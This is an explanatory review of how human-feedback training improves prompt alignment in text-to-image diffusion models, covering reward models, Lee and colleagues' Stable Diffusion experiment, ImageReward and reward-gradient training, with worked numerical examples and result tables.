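# Learning from human feedback to improve text-to-image models: the evidence and its limits

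## Image generators, prompt alignment and human feedback

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that generates an image to match a written description, called the prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Flux and OpenAI's DALL-E series. Developers first pre-train such a model on a very large collection of images with accompanying text, most of it from the web. The model can then draw almost any subject in almost any style, but it often gets part of the prompt wrong. For example, a prompt for three apples may yield four, or two colours may end up on the wrong objects.

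Since 2023 researchers have tried to reduce these errors with a further round of training, in which they adjust the generator using people's judgements of generated images. The idea comes from language models, where reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) led to ChatGPT. In their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used preference training on its large base models. Researchers still disagree about how much of the benefit is in prompt alignment, meaning how fully and correctly an image matches its prompt. It is also unclear how far any gain extends to new prompts, larger amounts of feedback and stronger generators.

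### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real image with its caption and mixes random noise into the image, from a little to enough to hide it completely. The network receives the noisy image, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate over a very large number of images.

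Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampling program removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, typically tens of times, until an image is left. Many models do this on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduces computation, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels at the end.

A flow model learns to predict a direction instead of estimating noise. In the common version, training picks a random point on the straight line between a noise sample and a real image, and the network predicts the direction along that line toward the image. To generate an image, the model follows the predicted direction in small steps. Both kinds of model pose much the same problem for human feedback, because they build an image over many steps and people normally judge only the final image.

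A separate network called a text encoder turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The image network uses these numbers at every step through attention, which computes how strongly each word should influence each region of the image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on failures with multi-part prompts, notes that newer designs add T5, a language model, because CLIP's representation loses much of a sentence's structure.

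This training does not directly check whether the number of apples in an image matches the caption. The caption lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps the model estimate the noise. When there is little noise, the picture already shows how many apples there are, so the model does not need the caption to tell it the number.

### Why pre-training leaves errors

Training captions are an obvious possible cause of poor prompt alignment. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues list what people leave out when they caption an image: background objects, the position, number, colour and size of things, and any text in the scene. Many web captions do not describe the image at all. In one of the paper's examples, the text beside a photograph of a white bathtub reads "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

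In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) counted spatial words in several caption collections. In LAION, a web-scraped collection widely used to train image generators, "left" appeared in 0.27% of captions, "above" in 0.16% and "below" in 0.05%. Eleven such terms, including "large" and "small", together appeared about six times per hundred captions. A network trained on such captions has few examples from which to learn what "to the left of" looks like.

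Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2025), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, attribute more of the problem to the architecture. Attention processes all parts of an image in parallel and has no step that enumerates objects, so the network has to represent "five" implicitly, in continuous weights. Across the benchmarks they surveyed, counting errors grew faster than the number in the prompt. Models do even worse when a prompt combines several demands. Suppose a model gets the count right 70% of the time, and does equally well at positioning objects and at leaving out forbidden ones. If the three were independent, it would satisfy a prompt with all three demands about 34% of the time. Vatsa and colleagues argue that the demands interfere with one another, and the joint rate is nearer 20% in their worked example, which is an illustration and not a measurement of any one model.

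*ORCA* offers a third explanation, which places the fault between the two networks. In this account, the text encoder keeps the structure of the prompt, but in a form shaped by language modelling, and the denoising loss does not directly reward matching that form to vision.

How much feedback can help depends on which explanation is right. If thin captions cause the errors, then any training signal that carries information about counts and positions ought to help, whether or not it comes from people. If the architecture causes them, no signal will help much. Results since 2023 are evidence against the strong form of the architectural explanation, at least for short prompts. In *GENEVAL*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) found that the best open model they tested placed two objects correctly in 15% of images and gave two objects the right colours in 35%. *EPIC* (2026), which steers generation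 without retraining the model, describes the same benchmark as substantially saturated. *ORCA* (October 2026) still reports swapped attributes, inverted relations and wrong counts on harder combinations, although its own experiments used small research models whose scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### Four qualities that a single rating can hide

People who judge a generated image may have any of four things in mind, and studies often merge them.

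Prompt alignment is how well the image matches the text. If the prompt asks for a yellow cat and the image shows a black one, alignment is poor however good the cat looks. Fidelity is how natural and free of defects the image looks, regardless of the prompt, so a hand with six fingers lowers fidelity. Aesthetic appeal covers light, colour, composition and style. Overall preference is a person's choice of which image they would rather have, and it combines the other three with no weights set in advance.

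In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three annotators rate each of about 18,000 images from 1 to 5, with separate scores for plausibility (their word for fidelity), alignment, aesthetics and overall quality. The annotators also marked the faulty spots in the image and the words of the prompt that the image did not match.

Few studies are so careful. *ImageReward* (2023), whose scorer many later studies use, asked for separate marks, but the top mark on its scale for image errors required a "beautiful" picture as well as a correct one, so that mark still depended partly on aesthetics. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) asked raters for a single ranking of three images by alignment, aesthetic quality and coherence together, and counted realism as part of aesthetics.

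Evidence is mixed on how much prompt alignment affects people's overall preference between images. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 raters compare pairs of images on six separate attributes and overall. Overall ratings followed aesthetics closely. They followed object adherence, meaning whether the image contains the things named in the prompt, less than any other attribute. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) concludes that preference is closely tied to alignment, and shows pairs in which the preferred image has the two portals described in the prompt and the rejected image has only one.

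The two findings are probably compatible. People mark an image down when it lacks something the prompt asked for, but when both images contain the requested objects, as modern generators usually manage, they choose by appearance. Parthasarathy and colleagues' data fit this reading, since correct arrangement of the objects, which is harder to get right than their presence, correlated strongly with the overall rating. Their raters were mostly AI researchers, though a check against college students gave similar ratings.

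Prompt alignment and visual appeal can also conflict. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote prompts that ask for murky light or clashing colours. They found that HPSv3, a recent scorer trained on human preferences, scored the prettier image higher than the one that followed the prompt more than half the time.

So a generator can win more comparisons without following prompts any better. *Divide, Evaluate, and Refine* (2023), for example, reported that a version of Stable Diffusion tuned on human preferences made more attractive images, but its advantage in matching the text was not significant as prompts grew more complex.

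### The feedback loop

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), an early experiment on Stable Diffusion, follows a loop that later work has varied in its details:

1. Researchers choose a set of prompts and generate several images for each.
2. People judge the images. They may mark each one good or bad, give it a mark on a scale, pick the better of two or rank a larger group.
3. Researchers train a reward model on the judgements. It takes a prompt and an image and outputs one number, a prediction of how well people would judge that image. It usually starts from CLIP or BLIP, two existing models that match images with text.
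4. Researchers update the generator so that images with high scores become more likely, and they may then begin again with images from the updated model.

Researchers use a reward model because people judge images slowly. For one large dataset, HPD v2, 57 paid annotators supplied nearly 800,000 comparisons, but a training run can still need scores for images that none of them has seen.

The fourth step has several versions. Reward-weighted training fine-tunes the generator on its own images, counting each in proportion to its score. Reward-gradient training passes the reward model's gradient back through the image and adjusts each of the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score. Online reinforcement learning generates new images with the current model and trains it to make high-reward images more likely. Many versions add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving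 far from the pre-trained baseline (the generator before any feedback). The general objective is the average reward minus β times the distance from the baseline, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

Those choices usually come as preference pairs: two images for one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The standard loss for training a reward model on them is

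loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred − score of rejected)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which treats the sigmoid of the difference as the probability that a person prefers the first item. Say the reward model gives one image 1.0 and the other 0.2. The difference is 0.8 and its sigmoid is 0.69, so the scores imply a 69% chance that a person prefers the first image. If the person did prefer it, the loss is 0.37. If the person chose the other one, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores harder in the opposite direction.

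The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 would give the same loss as any other pair 0.8 apart, so a raw score means nothing on its own, and comparisons within one prompt don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice. Choosing an image for its lighting produces the same record as choosing it for showing the correct number of apples.

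### The usual measures

Human win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the trained model's image to another model's image for the same prompt. The other model is often the baseline, and a win rate of 50% means no difference. Researchers consider human comparison the gold standard, but the win rate depends on which of the four qualities the raters had in mind.

CLIP score measures alignment as the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image, often multiplied by 100. Differences between models tend to be small. Betker and colleagues reported scores of 32.0 for DALL-E 3 and 30.5 for Stable Diffusion XL, while on another set of prompts an AI judge passed 70% of DALL-E 3's images and 47% of Stable Diffusion XL's.

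FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier extracts features from both sets, and FID is the distance between the two feature distributions, so lower is better. FID does not take the prompt into account, so it measures only realism and variety.

GenEval is a program that checks whether an image matches its prompt. Its 553 template prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, colour, relative position, and two objects in two colours. An object detector finds the objects, and CLIP classifies their colours. An image passes only if it gets everything in the prompt right. Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. GenEval is now dated, however. When *EPIC* had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of its images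 that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 passed 190. Other checkers, reviewed in *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026), turn the prompt into questions ("is the cube blue?") that a vision-language model answers from the image.

Studies also report reward scores as test results. The meaning of a higher score then depends on what the reward model was trained on. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that the LAION aesthetic predictor rates beauty independently of the prompt, whereas PickScore was trained on people's overall choices. Liu and colleagues warn that the practice becomes circular when the reported score is the one the image generator was trained to raise.

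Researchers interpret these results in three ways. Some conclude that training on human feedback makes images match their prompts better than the baseline's do. Others think it mostly teaches generators to produce whatever a flawed scorer rates highly. A third group accepts that alignment improves but argues that better captions, automatic checkers or selection among several images can achieve the same gain without human feedback.

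## The case for human feedback: good-or-bad ratings on Stable Diffusion

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, released in February 2023, Kimin Lee and eight colleagues at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on people's judgments of whether images matched their prompts. They asked only about this match, and used prompts so simple that the answer was usually obvious. Many later studies instead asked people which image they preferred, which depends on looks as well as on how well the image matches the prompt.

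### Prompts and labels

The team built its prompts from templates that combined 25 objects, such as a dog, a cake, a vase and an airplane, with nine colours, the numbers one to six, and eight backgrounds, such as a forest, the moon and San Francisco. Typical prompts use one attribute, as in "A green colored dog", "Four dogs" and "A dog on the moon". Others combine all three, as in "Five white dogs in the city". The team kept five of the objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) out of the labelled data to test on them later.

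Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated 27,528 images from about 2,700 such prompts, with 60 images per prompt for some kinds of prompt and 6 for others. Two people labelled the images for training. They saw three images at a time for one prompt and marked each as good (well aligned with the prompt) or bad. They could skip images that were hard to judge, and the team left skipped images out of training.

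| Kind of prompt | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

Stable Diffusion handled colours and backgrounds fairly well but got most counts wrong. It did about as badly on the combined prompts, probably because many of them include a number. The team balanced the dataset between good and bad labels, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the model's real error rate. Still, the model produced some correct images for every kind of prompt, and the training method depends on that.

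### A reward model trained on good-or-bad labels

The reward model is small. CLIP turns the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers, and a two-layer network takes both lists and outputs a reward between 0 and 1. The team trained this network on about 23,000 of the labelled images and kept the rest for validation. The first part of its loss is the squared error

(label − reward)²

where the label is 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. If the network gives a reward of 0.7 to a good image, the loss is 0.09. If it gives 0.7 to a bad image, the loss is 0.49. Over many images this loss is lowest when the reward equals the probability that a labeller would mark the image good. A reward of 0.8 therefore has a meaning of its own, unlike the scores of a reward model trained on preference pairs, where only differences count.

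However, a network can lower the squared error without measuring whether the image matches the prompt. Labellers approved 70% of the images for colour prompts and 34% of those for count prompts, so a network that gave higher rewards to colour prompts would do better than chance. The team added a second loss, called prompt classification, that this shortcut does not satisfy.

For each image that labellers marked good, a program writes several altered prompts. If the original was "red dog", the altered prompts might include "blue dog" and "green dog". The reward model scores the image against every prompt in the group, and the following formula turns the rewards into a probability for the original:

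P(original) = exp(reward for original / T) / sum over all prompts in the group of exp(reward / T)

The constant T is 2, and the loss is −log P(original). Suppose there are five prompts in the group. If the image gets the same reward with all of them, P is 0.20 and the loss is 1.61. If it gets 0.9 with the original and 0.2 with each of the other four, P rises to 0.26 and the loss falls to 1.34. Training thus pushes the reward model to score the same picture lower when the description is wrong. The full loss is

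reward-model loss = squared error + 0.5 × prompt-classification loss

The altered prompts require no human time, since each image labelled good can be paired with several wrong descriptions. It is less clear how hard these descriptions were to rule out. The team's written example changes only the colour, but its pseudocode picks the number, colour, object and place at random, so nearly every altered prompt would also name a different object. CLIP can easily tell a dog from a bicycle, so if the real program worked like the pseudocode, the reward model would have learned less about counting from this loss than the example suggests.

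The team tested the reward model on pairs of new images for the same prompt, checking whether it gave the higher reward to the image people preferred. It did so about 80% of the time on prompts outside the labelled data, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward model was more accurate than CLIP score. Prompt classification improved its accuracy on both seen and unseen prompts, while halving the number of images per prompt lowered accuracy on both.

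That last result is an early sign that more feedback helps, but it concerns only the reward model. The team did not report how well images from a generator trained with the weaker reward model matched their prompts. The team considered 80% too low and called for a larger, more diverse set of labels.

### Reward-weighted training

The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by reward-weighted training, with a loss that has two terms:

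generator loss = average over generated images of [−reward × log p(image given prompt)] + β × average over real images of [−log p(image given caption)]

Here p is the probability that the generator gives to an image. Lowering −log p makes the image more likely, so the first term trains the generator to imitate its own earlier outputs, especially those with high rewards. The second term is ordinary pre-training on real captioned images, weighted by β. This term ties the generator to real images, whereas a KL penalty would tie it to the baseline.

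A diffusion model cannot easily compute p, so training replaces it with the squared error of the noise estimate, which is multiplied by the reward. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, shows that this reward-weighted error is, apart from a constant, an upper bound on the first term.

Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, every weight is positive. For the prompt "Four dogs", an image showing four dogs might get a reward of 0.9, and one showing three might get 0.1. Their contributions to the loss are then −0.9 × log p(first image) and −0.1 × log p(second image). Reducing the loss makes both images more likely, although the wrong image has only a ninth of the weight. No term in the loss makes bad images less likely, and *ImageReward* identifies their remaining influence as a weakness of the method.

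How much harm this does depends on how common bad images are. If the generator fitted the weighted data perfectly, it would produce each image in proportion to its original frequency times its reward. Bad images made up 64% of the count images that received a label. With a reward of 0.9 for every good image and 0.1 for every bad one, the bad share would fall to

(61.0 × 0.1) / (61.0 × 0.1 + 34.4 × 0.9) = 16%

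That would be a large improvement. But if the baseline gets a prompt right once in a hundred tries, the same rewards would leave 92% of the images wrong. Fan and colleagues note more generally that this kind of training only imitates good examples the pre-trained model already produces. It can make correct images more frequent, but there is nothing to imitate if the baseline never produces one.

A KL penalty would not fix this. Fan and colleagues showed that, in reward-weighted training, one form of the penalty amounts to adding a constant to every reward. If the constant is 1, the rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 become weights of 1.9 and 1.1, so the correct image counts less than twice as much as the wrong one, instead of nine times as much.

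Lee's team relied on extra data to keep the images natural. They generated 16,000 more images without human labels and scored them with the reward model. For the second term, they used 625,000 real images from LAION that an automatic aesthetic scorer had selected. The text encoder stayed frozen, so only the image network changed. Training ran for 10,000 updates, each on 256 generated and 256 real images. It used each generated image about 65 times and each real image about four times, so the model could easily have overfitted to the generated ones.

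### Nine raters compare the models

The team tested the fine-tuned model on 120 prompts, 60 with objects from the labelled data and 60 with the five held-out objects. For each prompt, nine raters saw four images from the fine-tuned model and four from the baseline, without knowing which was which. They chose the set that matched the prompt better or declared a tie, and judged fidelity separately.

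The fine-tuned model won 50% of the alignment comparisons with at least seven of nine votes. The team calls this a two-thirds vote, though seven of nine is 78%.

It also describes the result as an improvement of up to 47%. This is probably the percentage of comparisons the fine-tuned model won minus the percentage it lost. It is not the increase in the share of correct images. Later in the paper, the team describes winning 20% of comparisons against another method and losing 10% as a 10% gain. Calculated the same way, 50% won and 3% lost would give 47%. The paper does not state the 3%, so this is an inference, but the individual votes are consistent with it. Averaged over the six groups in the table below, 61% of votes went to the fine-tuned model and 12% to the baseline, a net of 49 points.

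| Alignment votes for the fine-tuned model against the baseline | Win (%) | Lose (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, seen objects | 58.9 ± 19.5 | 10.0 ± 7.1 | 31.1 ± 26.2 |
| Colour, unseen objects | 57.2 ± 8.5 | 14.4 ± 9.6 | 28.3 ± 16.3 |
| Count, seen objects | 69.4 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 18.9 ± 10.7 |
| Count, unseen objects | 69.4 ± 16.1 | 8.3 ± 2.4 | 22.2 ± 18.0 |
| Background, seen objects | 53.3 ± 13.3 | 14.4 ± 6.4 | 32.2 ± 18.0 |
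| Background, unseen objects | 55.6 ± 9.6 | 11.1 ± 9.9 | 33.3 ± 18.9 |

The spreads are probably standard deviations between raters, which is how Fan and colleagues report theirs. They are large for colour prompts with seen objects, where raters evidently disagreed about when to call a tie. Wins still far exceed losses in every row.

The gain was largest for counts, where the baseline had the most room to improve. The fine-tuned model won the same share of votes on counts of unseen objects (wolves and tigers) as on counts of seen ones (dogs and cakes), though the team notes that the counts for unseen objects were "not always perfect".

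Raters compared sets of four images, so a 69% win rate does not mean that 69% of the images had the right number of objects. If the baseline drew the right number in 34% of images and the fine-tuned model in 60%, and raters picked whichever set had more correct images, the fine-tuned model would win 66% of comparisons, lose 13% and tie 21%. That is close to the actual votes on counts. The team did not measure the share of correct images this way, and real raters may also have given credit for near misses. But this rough calculation shows that a model could get similar votes while still drawing the wrong number of objects in many images.

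### Fidelity and variety

The evidence on fidelity is less consistent. The team reports that fine-tuning reduced fidelity somewhat, "15% compared to 10%", which must mean that the baseline won 15% of the fidelity comparisons by at least seven votes and the fine-tuned model won 10%. But the individual votes, averaged over the same six groups, favored the fine-tuned model, with 45% for it, 36% for the baseline and 19% for a tie.

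The raters disagreed strongly about fidelity. For colour prompts with seen objects, the fine-tuned model's share of the votes was 53.9%, with a spread of 39.4 points. A few raters who nearly always favoured the fine-tuned model could raise its average without giving it many seven-vote wins. Some of them may have let prompt alignment influence their view of fidelity.

The FID scores suggest a real drawback. The team measured FID on about 40,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and varied the contents of the training data. The last column gives the average reward on the 120 test prompts.

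| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Human-labelled images only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Human-labelled and unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, with real images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Training on the human-labelled images alone nearly doubled FID, and the team found the resulting images poor, which they attributed to overfitting. Adding the unlabelled images, scored only by the reward model, lowered FID and raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.79. Adding the real images lowered FID further without reducing the reward, though FID stayed above the baseline's.

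Neither column is a reliable measure by itself. The rewards come from the same reward model that weighted the training images, the circularity Liu and colleagues warn about. If the rewards were probabilities of a good label, the last column would mean that correct images rose from 43% to 79% of the total. There is no direct check on this because the team did not have people mark the test images good or bad. For FID, *ImageReward* compared six generators and found a rank correlation of only 0.09 with human judgement, where 1 would be full agreement.

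For some prompts, the fine-tuned model produced oversaturated colours and images that did not look like photographs. It sometimes repeated an object within an image, or made images for the same prompt that were too similar. The team attributes the oversaturation to its labels. The labellers judged mainly how well an image matched its prompt, so highly saturated images got good marks and the model learned to make more of them.

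Fan and colleagues saw the same oversaturation when they ran reward-weighted training with a different reward model, and they attributed it to the fixed set of generated images. Adding a KL penalty reduced the problem but generally gave lower rewards. To fix it, they used online reinforcement learning. Lee (2023), in *Learning from Human Feedback for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, also reports that this works better than the original method on both alignment and fidelity.

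### Selecting from sixteen images

The team also tried using the reward model without fine-tuning, through best-of-n selection. For each test prompt, they generated 16 images with the original Stable Diffusion and kept the four with the highest rewards. Raters compared these with four random images from the same generator. The selected images won 46% of the alignment comparisons by at least seven votes, compared with 50% for fine-tuning. Selection did not reduce fidelity, as expected, since every image came from the unchanged generator.

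In a direct comparison, the fine-tuned model had a modest advantage in alignment. It won 20% of comparisons by at least seven votes and lost 10%. On fidelity it won 3% and lost 20%. The individual votes on alignment show where the advantage lay:

| Prompts | Selection against baseline: win / lose (%) | Fine-tuned model against selection: win / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, seen objects | 51.7 / 20.6 | 34.4 / 27.2 |
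| Colour, unseen objects | 47.8 / 20.0 | 40.0 / 23.3 |
| Count, seen objects | 67.8 / 12.8 | 32.8 / 35.0 |
| Count, unseen objects | 62.2 / 8.3 | 53.3 / 27.2 |
| Background, seen objects | 47.8 / 10.0 | 31.7 / 24.4 |
| Background, unseen objects | 62.8 / 7.2 | 33.9 / 21.7 |

Much of the fine-tuned model's lead comes from prompts for counts of unseen objects. It also did worst on fidelity on these prompts, with 26% of votes against 52% for selection. On counts of seen objects, selection was slightly ahead on alignment. It is unclear why the two groups differ so much, and some of the difference may be chance. If the team divided the test prompts evenly, each row is based on about 20 prompts, which use only five objects between them.

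Selection also relies on human feedback, because the reward model learned from the same labels, but it leaves the generator unchanged. It did about as well as changing the generator, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having a scorer that could recognise a correct image. The original Stable Diffusion was already producing some correct images among its failures, which is further evidence that its architecture did not make counting impossible, at least for numbers up to four or five.

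However, selection only works if some of the generated images are correct. If the baseline gets a count right 34% of the time, 16 tries will contain at least four correct images about 85% of the time, and a perfect scorer could then fill the whole set of four with correct images. At a success rate of 5%, 16 tries would produce fewer than one correct image on average. Reward-weighted training also depends on the baseline's successes, so the two methods probably fail on many of the same prompts.

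Selection requires generating four images for every one kept, each time someone uses the model, whereas fine-tuning takes a fixed amount of computation and is done only once. The team notes that a developer could also do both, by selecting among the fine-tuned model's images.

### Narrow prompts and one generator

The experiment's main strength is that it tested prompt alignment directly, using human judges, and found a margin too large to attribute to noise. Most of its weaknesses come from the limited range of what it tested.

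The five unseen objects are not very new. Four are mammals and the fifth is a rose. The training objects included a dog, a cat, a lion and a horse, and a wolf is similar to a dog, as a tiger is to a lion. Stable Diffusion would also have seen all five many times in pre-training, as the team acknowledges. So the result shows that what the model learns about "four" or "green" can carry over from one familiar object to a similar one.

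It is also unclear how strictly the team held these objects out. It defines "unseen" as absent from the human-labelled data, and it describes the generated training images as coming from "the tested text prompts". If those prompts included the held-out objects, some of the 16,000 unlabelled images could have shown tigers and wolves, and the generator would have trained on them. In a footnote listing the five objects, the team says it used them only for evaluation, which suggests that the training prompts excluded them, but the rest of the paper does not settle the question.

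The test prompts reuse the training templates. For example, the generator was trained on "A red colored dog" and tested on "A red colored wolf". None of the prompts described an image with two different objects, a spatial relation or written text. The human test also left out the most complex training prompts. More than half of the labelled images came from combined prompts such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", but the votes cover colour, count and background separately. The closest test prompts are "Two brown bears" and "Two red roses", which name colours those objects often have anyway. The team shows sample images for combined prompts, including "Four tigers in the field", but these are much weaker evidence than votes from nine raters on each of 60 prompts.

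The team did not report a training run in which every generated image had the same weight. Such a run would have separated the effect of the rewards from the effect of further training on these templates and on attractive real images. The selection result partly fills this gap, because there the reward model improved alignment without any fine-tuning.

Finally, the team fine-tuned only one generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5. They expected the method to work on others, such as Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but did not test it on them. A generator that rarely miscounts would produce fewer bad images to learn from and leave less room for improvement. The template prompts are also not much like the long and varied requests that people type. When *ImageReward* tried reward-weighted training on prompts from real users, raters preferred the baseline.

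## The case for human feedback: preferences on real users' prompts

The test in which reward-weighted training did worse than the baseline comes from *ImageReward*, a larger study by Jiazheng Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. They took thousands of prompts that real users had typed, had people rank images for each one by overall preference, and trained a reward model on the rankings. They then used the reward model in Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), an early form of reward-gradient training.

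### Rankings for 8,878 prompts

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had given to Stable Diffusion, along with the resulting images. Many of these prompts are near-copies of each other, so the team used a program that compares prompts by meaning to pick 10,000 varied ones. They are very different from "Four dogs". One prompt in the collection begins "Medieval old king, rpg character, hearthstone, fantasy, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting". Most of those words describe a style, so it is hard to say exactly when an image has satisfied the prompt.

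Each prompt came with four to nine images. Annotators from a professional labelling company first rated every image from 1 to 7 for alignment, for fidelity and overall, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, violence or sexual content. The boxes recorded harmlessness, the team's third criterion. Annotators then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. The system rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier ratings.

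The team tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers or with the other annotators. One annotator ranked the images for each prompt, and an inspector checked the work. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs of compared images, or about 15 per prompt.

For most tasks, the written guidelines for these rankings gave fidelity and harmlessness priority over alignment. An image that clearly matched the prompt better could still rank higher, but only if its other faults were slight. Fidelity faults were also common. Annotators found malformed or incoherent body parts in 21% of images, averaged over the prompt categories. A reward model trained on these rankings therefore learns a good deal about hands and faces, and probably less about whether an image contains everything in the prompt.

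### How well the reward model predicts people's choices

The team built the reward model on BLIP. The part of BLIP it uses combines the image and the text through attention between words and image regions, whereas CLIP processes the two separately and compares the results at the end. A small added network turns the output into a score. The team trained the model with the standard loss for preference pairs. It overfitted quickly, and the team got the best results by freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers.

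The reward model scored the annotator's preferred image higher in 65.1% of 6,399 pairs from 466 held-out prompts. CLIP score did so in 54.8% and the LAION aesthetic predictor in 57.4%, where guessing would give 50%. PickScore, which had about four times as many comparisons to train on, reached 62.8%. However, the test favours Xu's model, because the team's own annotators labelled the test pairs under the same guidelines as the training data.

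An accuracy of 65% is low for a model meant to stand in for human judgement, but people did not agree with each other much more often. On a separate set of 40 prompts with 778 image pairs, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two researchers 71.2%. The reward model agreed with annotators 65.3% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, and with researchers 64.5% of the time.

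It may still have had room to improve, depending on how difficulty varied across pairs. If every pair were equally hard, two annotators would agree 65.3% of the time if each picked the majority's favourite about 78% of the time. A perfect predictor of the majority would then match a single annotator on about 78% of pairs. At the other extreme, if some pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were a coin toss, the ceiling would be about 65%.

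Noise probably explains only part of the disagreement. The annotators' majority choice matched the researchers' choices 73.4% of the time, against 65.3% for a single annotator, so a vote removes some of the noise. The team suggests that using several annotators per prompt might give more consistent labels. These agreement figures are rough, though. In the same table, single annotators agree with the majority of annotators only 53.9% of the time, less often than with each other, which is hard to explain if the majority was a simple vote.

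The team also varied the amount of training data:

| Prompts used for training | Accuracy with BLIP (%) | Accuracy with CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original similarity score) | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.1 | not reported |
| 2,000 | 63.2 | not reported |
| 4,000 | 64.7 | 61.9 |
| 8,000 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

Accuracy rose at every step, and the team expected more annotation to raise it further. But the first 1,000 prompts added 5.3 points, and the next 7,000 added 2.1. Changing the starting model mattered about as much as those 7,000 prompts, since BLIP with 1,000 prompts did as well as CLIP with 8,000. With 6,399 test pairs, chance could move each figure by a point or so, so the last step, from 64.7% to 65.1%, is weak evidence of continued improvement. Like the test by Lee's team, this one measured the reward model, not the images from a generator trained with it.

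A scorer with 65% accuracy can still be useful for choosing among many images. Given eight images for a prompt, the reward model's top choice was the annotator's favourite 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 27.2% for CLIP score. When people compared the top three images that different scorers selected from sets of 9, 25 or 64, the reward model's selections beat CLIP's 69.3% of the time. The team's claim that the model outperforms CLIP "by 38.6%" evidently refers to this win rate minus the 30.7% loss rate.

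### Reward-gradient training step by step

Selecting from 64 images is slow, so the team wanted a generator that would produce a good image on the first try. Reward-weighted training was one option, but it uses each reward only as a single number that sets how strongly the generator should imitate a whole image. Because a reward model is a neural network, training can also use its gradient, which shows how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a 512 by 512 colour image, the gradient contains 786,432 values instead of one. Training can pass this gradient back into the generator and adjust the weights that produced those pixels.

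The difficulty is that the generator runs dozens of times to make one image. Passing the gradient back through every run requires a great deal of memory, and the gradient can grow out of control on the way. ReFL avoids this by stopping early and guessing the rest. At any step of denoising, the network's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished image:

predicted image = (noisy image − σ × estimated noise) / α

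where α and σ are the proportions of image and noise at that step. The reward model can score this prediction without waiting for the remaining steps.

Early predictions are poor because many finished images are still possible when the image is nearly all noise, and a network trained to minimise squared error predicts something like their average. If a dog could end up on the left or the right, the prediction may have a faint smear on both sides. Xu's team tracked the scores over 40 denoising steps. The predictions for all images scored low up to about step 15, the better ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and from step 30 on the scores generally separated good images from bad. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) likewise describe such one-step predictions as informative mainly when little noise remains.

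One round of ReFL then goes as follows:

1. The program takes a prompt and a fresh sample of noise, and picks a random step between 30 and 40.
2. The generator denoises the image up to that step. The program does not store the intermediate calculations that a gradient would need.
3. The generator runs once more, this time with those calculations stored, and the program jumps straight to the predicted image.
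4. The reward model scores the prediction against the prompt.
5. The program computes the gradient of the score back through the reward model, the image and that one run of the generator, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score.

The loss for the last step is

reward loss = λ × φ(reward)

where λ is 0.001 and φ converts the reward into a loss. The team gives φ only as ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the loss, so the program presumably applies ReLU to something like a target minus the reward. Otherwise it would be training the generator to make worse images.

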